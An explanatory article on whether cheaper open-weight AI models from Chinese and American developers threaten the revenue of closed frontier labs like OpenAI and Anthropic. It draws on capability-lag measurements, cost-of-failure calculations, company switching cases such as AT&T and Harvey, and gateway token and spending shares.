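# Open-weight AI models as a threat to frontier labs' revenue, and the reply from market growth

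## Open-weight models, closed models and the argument in outline

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models are available only through their developer or its licensed partners. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, make most of their money from closed models. Both are frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. By the middle of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and other Chinese developers had published open-weight models that businesses could use for part of the same work at a much lower price, and Meta and Nvidia were publishing American ones. The effect on the labs' income mattered to investors because both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* said the labs' expected valuations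 depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

### What a firm gets when it gets the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training and then stored as a very large file. When someone sends the model a text, software splits it into tokens (units of roughly a short word or part of one), turns the tokens into numbers and passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until these predictions are good.

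Running the model requires the file, fairly standard software and a computer with enough memory, but not the training data or the developer's consent for each request. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, gives a range of sizes from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, its file would take up about 400 gigabytes.

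A firm with its own copy can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks. The developer cannot raise the price of that copy or withdraw it from service, as it can with a closed model, whose file stays on servers that the developer or its partners control.

### Open weights are not open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of the term, requires more than open weights. According to its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), an open-source model comes with its weights, the code used to train it, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built the data. Few prominent models meet that standard. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable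 open releases against OSI's requirements and found that none included the data recipe. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is fully open, and researchers have used its full training data to study how a model memorizes and forgets, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

A developer can attach a permissive license to the weights and still withhold the data and training code, or publish the weights under terms that limit commercial use. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an OSI-approved license, which does not by itself make them open source.

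A business that wants cheaper document summaries mainly needs the weights and a license that permits this use. The missing training data and code matter more over time, because a firm with only the weights can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. To get a substantially better successor, it has to wait for the original developer or another one to train and release it.

### One request, three routes

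Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarize a customer's claim file. The file runs to 10,000 tokens and the summary to 500.

It could send the file to a closed lab's own service, where a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model and charges for the tokens read and written. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, reading the file costs 5 cents and writing the summary costs 1.25 cents. The lab pays for the computing, much of which it rents. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's two largest suppliers, and that compute and infrastructure took 48% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The lab also receives the contents of the claim file, since the model has to process them. The contract determines what the lab may keep and for how long. Some customers obtain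 zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions.

The insurer can also buy the same closed model through a cloud company. Amazon and Google, for example, both resell Claude. The cloud company then bills the insurer, keeps a cut and passes the rest to the lab. The insurer also has one more company's data terms to read.

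The second route is an inference provider, a company that downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own hardware and also charges by the token. The insurer's money goes to the provider and its suppliers of chips and power. The model's developer gets nothing from the sale unless a license or contract entitles it to a fee, and the provider, not the developer, sees the claim file. If the insurer instead uses the developer's own hosted service, such as DeepSeek's, the developer collects the payment and sees the file, much as a closed lab would. Many customers reach inference providers through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models through one connection, so the gateway also handles the text.

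On the third route, the insurer downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, so the claim file stays inside the company. It pays no per-token fee, but it does pay for hardware, electricity and the staff who keep the system working. Most of these costs continue even when the machines are idle.

A closed lab earns money from this summary only on the first route, directly or through a cloud reseller. But the insurer can send routine claims to an open model and disputed ones to Claude, and software can make that choice for each request, which is called routing. Microsoft has released a small model for routing, and Google's Gemini agent picks between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost, as Patience reports. So a lab can keep a customer but lose a large part of that customer's work.

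### How the labs earn money, and two ways to count it

Closed labs charge mainly through subscriptions and metered use. A subscription gives a person or an employee access for a flat fee, so if an employee starts sending half of her questions to an open model, the lab's revenue does not change until her employer cancels. Metered use is charged per token, so that revenue falls as soon as the requests stop. Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows revenue from these two sources and none from advertising. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising, according to The Daily Upside's *As costs mount, OpenAI touts early advertising win*.

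Most of the large revenue numbers in the news are annualized, meaning that a reporter or company has scaled up recent revenue, often one month's, to a full year. Recognized revenue is what a company books in its accounts for a period that has passed. The two can differ widely for a fast-growing company. A firm that earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month will earn $2.85 billion in December, an annualized rate of $34 billion, but only $21 billion over the whole year. Similarly, OpenAI generated $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025, and by February 2026 The Daily Upside was citing an annualized rate of $25 billion.

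An annualized figure also doesn't guarantee that customers will stay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If the account is accurate, that month's spending would have added $6 billion to an annualized total.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they record sales through partners. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, which controls the customer relationship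 and is responsible for delivering the product, or an agent in someone else's sale. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Recording only its own share would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by a modest 8% or so, which fits the 6–10% reduction that a source close to the company's finances gave to Axios.

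For OpenAI, the effect was large enough to mislead the market for more than a week. On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times published a lower figure, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI had "grossed up" the number it gave investors so that they could compare it with Anthropic's. By OpenAI's usual method, September's rate was almost $50 billion. Grossing up had added about 40%, far more than Anthropic would lose by switching the other way. That would make sense if OpenAI keeps a much smaller share of its partners' sales than Anthropic does, though neither Mills nor Reuters broke down the $20 billion.

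OpenAI did not lose $20 billion of business in those nine days. Checking whether open models have affected the labs' revenue requires comparing figures that use the same method and cover the same kind of period.

### The argument

Investors, executives and journalists have put the case against the labs in many forms. It comes down to four premises:

1. Open-weight models are good enough for much of the work that businesses now buy from closed labs, and they cost less.
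2. Businesses will move that work to open-weight models, or will be ready to.
3. Closed labs will then lose the sales, or will have to cut prices to keep them.
4. Developers will keep releasing strong open-weight models, so the pressure will last.

If all four hold, open-weight models erode the labs' revenue.

The first premise can hold even though open models trail the best closed ones by some months on most measures. It depends on how much business work is easy enough for that gap not to matter, and proponents of the argument think most of it is. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything builds apps with AI, told Gillin that firms using frontier models for every task are "chartering a jet to cross the street".

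The first premise doesn't guarantee the second, because switching takes work. A model can be good and cheap enough but still not be worth the trouble of testing, hosting and maintaining it. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, evidently thinks many firms will take the trouble. He told Axios that the risk of enterprises moving to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating".

The two halves of the third premise, lost sales and price cuts, need different evidence. Lost sales should show up as a shift in usage and spending toward open models. Price cuts may not cause such a shift, because customers stay with the same lab and pay less. Patience relies on the second half, arguing that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (August 2026) described both, with cost-conscious customers turning to Chinese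 developers and the American labs releasing cheaper models in response.

The fourth premise is about money, because training a strong model is expensive and a developer who gives away the weights earns nothing when somebody else hosts them. If releases stopped, the open models already released would remain usable, but closed models would pull ahead and premise 1 would hold for less and less of the work.

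"Erode" can mean that the labs' revenue falls, or that it keeps rising but ends up lower than it would have been without open-weight competition. The four premises directly support the second meaning. The first also requires the assumption that nothing else raises the labs' revenue by more than open models reduce it.

### A second reason to move, and the reply from growth

A firm might leave a closed lab over privacy as well as price. A model's developer can use the text that customers send to learn what people use the model for and where it fails, or for further training. But that text may contain a customer's trade secrets or its clients' medical records, which the customer would rather the lab didn't see or keep. Among more than 950 developers in a survey that Mozilla published in July 2026, cost and privacy were the top reasons for choosing a model. Anthropic discusses data retention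 for its Fable model in its stock-market filing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the issue among the company's troubles in a quarter of slower growth.

This data conflict strengthens the second premise. A firm that cares enough about confidentiality might run an open-weight model itself even if this saved no money. Moving to an inference provider would only change which outside company receives the data. Closed labs can respond with contracts, and Mozilla counts zero data retention (ZDR) among the protections that come with closed services.

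The reply on the labs' behalf starts from market growth. Revenue is market size multiplied by market share, so a seller can lose share and still earn more if the market grows fast enough. Suppose businesses spend $100 billion on models in one year and closed labs collect 90% of it. If spending reaches $300 billion two years later and the labs' share drops to 60%, their revenue still doubles from $90 billion to $180 billion. Anthropic's recent results at least show how fast a lab's revenue can grow, with second-quarter revenue rising from $787 million in 2025 to $11.6 billion in 2026.

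In the weaker version of this reply, growth merely hides the loss. At a 90% share the labs in the example would have collected $270 billion, so open models have cost them $90 billion, and once the market stops growing, any further loss of share will reduce their revenue. In the stronger version, growth offsets the loss, partly because cheap open models help create that growth. Firms try AI on tasks they would never have paid frontier prices for, find uses they did not expect, and bring the hardest of those to the closed labs. On this view, spending would not have reached $300 billion without open models, so the labs could not have collected the extra $90 billion.

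## When an open model can replace a closed one

An open-weight model can take over a piece of work if it is as capable as the work requires. Most published measurements cover only the model's capability. They usually report capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given capability level and an open one matching it.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model released by then and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Because benchmark scores are noisy, the researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model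 as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs, which is a generous test. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months looks like the low end. Epoch also warns that it may have underestimated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train toward, and because closed labs don't always release their best models. The private benchmark results matter more for the labs' revenue, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers.

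Mozilla measured the lag differently, using data from METR, which tests AI models on tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. The horizon of closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours.

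Mozilla concludes that either model does the job on tasks under eight hours. That is too strong for a business, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. A firm that needs 95% success has to stick to much shorter tasks, whichever model it uses. Mozilla also finds that the horizon of open models doubles faster than that of closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's figures don't show the gap closing, since the lag it found for 2026 is slightly longer than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

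Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still score well below the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. According to Mozilla, by September 1 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of its price, but the gap resets with every round of releases. A comparison made the week after a strong open release will therefore make the gap look smaller than it usually is.

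The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3. In September, it had put the lag at about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI safety institute had found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months.

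In the tests Mozilla lists, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 to 88.8. On real software-engineering jobs it trailed Fable 5 by 81.2 to 86.6. Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work, which means graders comparing two answers would prefer Fable's about 63% of the time. The widest gap is in finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Open models are four months behind on average, but that figure is of little use to a law firm that needs to search an entire case file in one pass.

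### Why a lag protects less than it seems to

For many business tasks, there is a level of ability beyond which a better model adds little. Suppose closed models became good enough to summarize an insurer's claims in January, and open models did in July. For those six months, only the closed lab could sell that service. From July on, the insurer can use either, and further improvement in closed models adds little to the summaries' usefulness. A steady six-month lag therefore protects closed labs only on tasks that their models first became able to do within the past six months, and on tasks that have no "good enough" level.

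*AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* (홍, 2026) presents Christian Catalini's version of this argument. He argues that once several models meet a task's requirements, buyers compare them on cost, speed, reliability and flexibility of deployment. He expects closed labs to keep work in new research, difficult coding, cyber defense and agent tasks with unclear requirements, because even a small advantage in those areas can be worth a great deal.

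It is harder to establish how much work open models can already do well enough, and many of the people offering estimates have something to sell. DevRev, which makes customer-support software, told Gillin that open and frontier models were almost equally accurate on its own benchmark of enterprise tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reach a similar view about more demanding work, judging GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

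*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the expense platform Ramp on what businesses buy from Anthropic. Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, made up only 6% of the tokens they bought and 11.4% of what they spent on its models, so even Anthropic's own customers did most of their work with its lesser models. This doesn't prove that an open model would have served them as well, but it means that the lead of the best closed models, where open models are furthest behind, matters for only a small part of what businesses buy.

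### Could AI-assisted research widen the gap?

The lag of around half a year could grow if closed labs' own models have begun to speed up the labs' research and open developers don't get the same benefit. Even if the lag stayed at six months, the gap in capability would grow, because a lab improving twice as fast gains twice as much in those six months.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this loss for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156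 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Customers, however, buy the finished model, which has also gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for solving problems and writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect this stage at all. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

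The break in the trend does not appear in measures of finished models, either Epoch's index or METR's own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain the mismatch.

The cause of the faster fall is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power all at once. In this view, the acceleration is a one-time catch-up that may have had little to do with AI.

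METR looked at the same issue from inside Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence allowed several interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

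Research at the closed labs has probably sped up, but as of autumn 2026 this had not pushed open models further behind on general measures. On September 1, Mozilla put the gap between the best closed and open models at five ECI points, below Epoch's average of eight for the first five months of the year. A wider gap is still only a forecast. If it comes, new tasks will move to open models more slowly, and the hardest work will become more valuable to closed labs. Closed labs still won't win back the claim summaries, because open models can already write them.

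### When the cheaper model costs less overall

A model that fails more often can still be the better buy. Its extra failures just have to cost less than the buyer saves on price. For each task, a firm pays the price of running the model and also, in the cases where the model fails, the cost of that failure. The expected total is

price + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure.

Writing this out for both models and comparing them gives a simple rule. The open model is cheaper overall when

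(closed success rate − open success rate) × cost of a failure < saving per task.

Suppose a closed model costs $0.50 per task and succeeds 97% of the time, and an open one costs $0.05 and succeeds 94% of the time. Over a hundred tasks, the open model saves $45 but fails three more times, so it is the better choice as long as a failure costs less than $15.

| Cost of one failure | Total per task, closed model | Total per task, open model |
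|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.56 | $0.17 |
| $15 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| $100 | $3.50 | $6.05 |

A failure might cost $2 if the model mislabels a support ticket and an employee fixes it in a few minutes, but $100 or far more if the model introduces a bug into a payment system. A company can therefore be right to use an open model for support tickets and a closed one for payment code. The break-even point also rises quickly as open models improve. If the difference in success rates shrinks from three points to one, the open model is the better choice whenever a failure costs less than $45.

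AT&T, the American telecom company, reported that quality fell by 2% when it used routers to send simpler tasks to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. If that means two more failures per hundred tasks, switching saves money as long as each failure costs less than 50 times the saving per task. At a saving of $0.50 per task, that limit is $25, or perhaps twenty minutes of a programmer's time. Switching would then lose money on code whose mistakes take an afternoon to find.

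A firm can use both models for the same kind of task. In a cascade, the open model tries every task first, the firm checks the results, and only the doubtful cases go to the closed model. At the prices above, if 20% of tasks go to the closed model, the average cost per task falls from $0.50 to $0.05 + 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.15. The closed lab now earns an average of $0.10 per task instead of $0.50, so it has lost 80% of its revenue from this customer, even though the customer still relies on it for everything difficult.

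The cascade's weak point is the check on the open model's answers. In this example the open model fails on only 6% of tasks but 20% are sent on to the closed model, so the firm pays twice for many tasks that the open model had already done well. Any bad answer that passes the check does as much damage as it would have done without one. Checking is cheap where software can do it, for instance by running tests on new code, and expensive where a lawyer has to read the output. Leaving aside the cost of checking, though, the cascade costs less than using the closed model alone as long as fewer than 90% of tasks are sent on.

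Routing avoids paying twice by predicting which model a task needs. In *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer describes a gateway that weighs speed, cost and expected quality at each turn of a conversation and can change models between turns. It also takes caching into account. A provider can make the next turn of a long conversation cheaper by reusing its earlier processing, but changing models loses that saving.

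### What companies moved, and what they kept

The best-known figures for AT&T and the dating app Tinder come from a Financial Times report of September 27, 2026. 이 (2026) relays the report in Korean in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*, and 机器之心 (2026) relays it in Chinese in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家*. AT&T was running about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and planned to raise this to 70% within a year. It processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small differences in price add up.

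Tan's New York Times story, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026), had reported the 40% figure three weeks earlier. Both newspapers quote Markus, so the two reports aren't independent confirmation. Tan gives the share in May as 20%, and in mid-August Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put it at about 25%. The share could have risen from 25% to 40% in less than four weeks, or the figures may not all count the same thing.

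AT&T adapts open models with its own data and uses them to transcribe calls and help with customer service, among other things. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* reports that AT&T based its OTel models on Google's open Gemma 4 because most general models lacked enough knowledge of telecoms. According to GSMA's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, the top three models on a set of telecom benchmarks are all specialized, though GSMA is not a neutral source, since it is the industry's association and supplied training data for OTel. If fine-tuning works this well elsewhere, the capability lag of general models understates what an open model can do in a company that has good data of its own.

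AT&T plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If it succeeds, the labs' revenue will "erode" in the weaker sense that AT&T will keep paying them as much as it does now, but less than it otherwise would have.

Tinder began moving some of its work to open models after its annual rate of AI spending rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million in July. It now sends them some requests from non-technical users. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, considers frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, and said that if open models match them, there will be no reason to pay for expensive closed ones. His estimate implies that most of Tinder's work doesn't need better models than today's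 frontier ones, but not that open models can already do that work.

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and counts OpenAI among its investors, had a more urgent reason to switch. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, meaning it spent $1.50 to deliver $1 of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. According to Nolan, Harvey says Tenet beats both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the labs lost existing business.

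Thomson Reuters also took existing work away from a closed lab, but the work was narrower. Its Thomson-1 model, which is based on Alibaba's open Qwen, will do document review that previously ran on Claude. Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, said that starting from a strong open model and specializing it deeply can produce capable AI at lower cost.

Cheap tokens from open models don't by themselves replace a finished product that office staff can start using the same day. Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34%, partly by using open models through inference providers, and kept its total AI bill flat from March while usage rose, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. It still gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent to more than 30,000 employees in October, after a pilot with 1,000, Constantin (2026) reports in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*.

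These cases show that some businesses replace closed models with open ones, but not how common this is, because companies rarely announce that they tried an open model and went back to Claude.

### What keeps firms from switching

Trying an open model is much easier than depending on one. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, conducted by the research firm SlashData for Mozilla, open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a real product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). The most common complaints about open models were infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), difficult deployment (23%) and a lack of specialized support (22%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

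Most of these complaints come down to fixed costs, which the choice rule leaves out. In the example with $2 failures, the open model saves $0.39 per task. If a firm needs one more engineer at $200,000 a year to host, test and update the model, it has to run about 513,000 tasks a year to break even. AT&T easily exceeds that, but a company with 10,000 tasks a year would save only $3,900 on models while spending $200,000 on the engineer. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that open models appeal most to heavily regulated firms and to those that have finished prototyping and want to lower costs at scale.

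An inference provider handles much of the hosting for a fee. Even AT&T, which has many engineers, chose a managed service from Microsoft for developing OTel 2.0 so that its teams would no longer have to run the infrastructure. The customer still has to test the model on its own tasks, repeat the tests whenever it switches models, and plan for outages. A firm that hosts its own model has to pay for spare machines or accept that its service will sometimes stop.

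Mozilla notes that, besides zero data retention (ZDR), closed labs' services come with a SOC 2 report (an outside audit of security controls) and terms for handling medical records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Permissive licenses for open models usually disclaim any warranty, so a firm that downloads the weights and gets a harmful result has no supplier to hold responsible. The firm can buy some of these protections from a provider, but that reduces what it saves by using an open model.

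Open-weight models raise security concerns for the firms that use them. Kulp reports that firms need to check where a model comes from to avoid malware, and that they can't inspect its training data for hidden problems. A firm that hosts the model itself also has to protect the server, a job it previously left to a lab with a large security team.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and some American buyers don't want them. Harman Kaur, technology chief at the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese models "tend to perform better" but that she didn't know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers. According to Tan, AT&T studies Chinese models but doesn't use them, and works with American ones such as Gemma and Meta's Llama. Buyers that rule out Chinese models face a longer lag behind closed models, since the best open model they will use may be well behind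 the best one available.

This reluctance is far from universal. In an IDC survey reported by The Next Web, 47% of 260 decision-makers at US firms with more than 1,000 employees said they used a Chinese-made model for at least one purpose. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear doubts that political bias would affect technical jobs such as choosing which software tool to call. Many users run Chinese models through paid hosting companies that keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

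Many large firms were still experimenting in August. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that open models were among clients' top three topics, but that he didn't see use "at scale at this point". Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was exploring open models while relying mostly on Anthropic's and Amazon's. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, thinks most software vendors are considering open models as a hedge against unstable token prices. The hedge doesn't reduce the labs' revenue until a firm uses it, but it gives the firm an alternative if prices rise.

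## How far businesses have moved, in tokens, customers and money

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through one large gateway and accounted for 14% of the spending there. In the same month, according to the expense platform Ramp, only 6.4% of the American businesses that paid for AI used a platform that gives access to open models. All three figures can be right, because token counts ignore price and customer counts ignore the size of each business.

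### Where things stood at the end of 2025

Large companies were leaning toward closed models at that point. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of these companies, 78% had OpenAI's models in everyday use and 44% had Anthropic's, and about 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI. More than a third preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since March 2024. Their main reasons were the fast improvement of closed models, a shortage of in-house AI specialists and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security. The executives also said the total costs of using open and closed models were converging.

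The survey, by the venture capital firm a16z, probably understates interest in open models. It left out startups, which often use fine-tuned open models, the executives were not a random sample, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI. If a little over a third of the executives prefer closed models, the rest either prefer open ones or have no preference.

Open models had a larger share on OpenRouter, a gateway that many independent developers use. They processed about 22–25% of its tokens for most of 2025, with a brief spike to 35% mid-year. Little of the traffic to DeepSeek, then the most popular open developer there, was office work. About 80% was role-play, in which people chat with an invented character, and 5% was programming.

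In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic, open models received 69% of the tokens sent to named models. Their share had jumped whenever several new open models came out close together, and then mostly stayed up. But OpenRouter's users can switch models daily and many are trying out new releases, so the open share there is probably well above that of businesses in general.

### Tokens

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway with more business traffic. Developers using it can change models by editing one line of code. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, and since May 2026 Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* has tracked which models process them.

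Open models had less than 10% of these tokens in December 2025, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) put their share at 11% in April and 29% in June. The share was 36% in July and 56% in August, with a single-day record of 62% on August 22. In mid-October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%. Vercel revises its older figures, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives 13% for April, but that difference is small compared with the rise.

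Google lost the most, falling from nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1% to a quarter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Most of this change happened in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants.

A provider could lose share and still process more tokens, because total volume grew by 59% in July. Anthropic's share fell by two percentage points, but its token count rose by nearly half, and closed models as a whole processed about 43% more tokens than in June. Google did lose business on this gateway, since the figures for June and July imply that its token count fell by about 29%.

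Open-weight models probably have a larger share of the gateway's traffic than of business use overall, because its customers can switch models more easily than most. The traffic excludes employees' use of ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and work that companies send directly to a lab. It also includes consumer products, which accounted for 43% of tokens in June, compared with 46% for products aimed at businesses.

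Two other gaps in the data lower the open share. In its token and spending figures, Vercel counts only four developers that serve their own open models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which are also open. The data also omits most models that firms run on their own machines.

In June, about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway had an open model in production. This figure counts every open model, whoever serves it. Most of these businesses had not yet put an open model to regular use, even though they could switch with one line of code.

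### From tokens to money

Open models' share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens because their tokens are cheaper. Let s be the open share of tokens, and let r be the average price of an open token divided by the average price of a closed one. If a closed token costs 1, then for each token sold, customers spend an average of sr on open models and 1 − s on closed ones. The open share of spending is therefore

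sr / (sr + 1 − s).

In June, open models had 29% of the gateway's tokens and just under 4% of its spending. These shares imply that an open token cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as a closed one. At the same price ratio, open models' record 62% share of tokens on August 22 would have been about 14% of spending (0.62 × 0.1 / (0.62 × 0.1 + 0.38)).

The price ratio has not stayed the same, as the monthly figures show:

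| Month in 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Open price ÷ closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 1/10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 1/6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 1/8 |

In July, customers started using more expensive open models, and open models' share of spending rose from 4% to 8.6%. Vercel attributes the entire rise to the latest releases from Moonshot and Z.ai, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved, although its volume grew. Customers used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for long agent tasks of a kind that had mostly gone to closed models, so the rise in spending share may matter more to the labs than the much larger rise in tokens since April.

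The ratio compares the average tokens people buy, not models of equal ability. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. A firm that uses Claude for hard problems is unlikely to switch to V4 Flash. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another open model, which Mozilla lists as two index points behind Claude Fable 5, cost 30% as much as Fable. A firm that wants to lose as little quality as possible will therefore save less than the average ratio implies.

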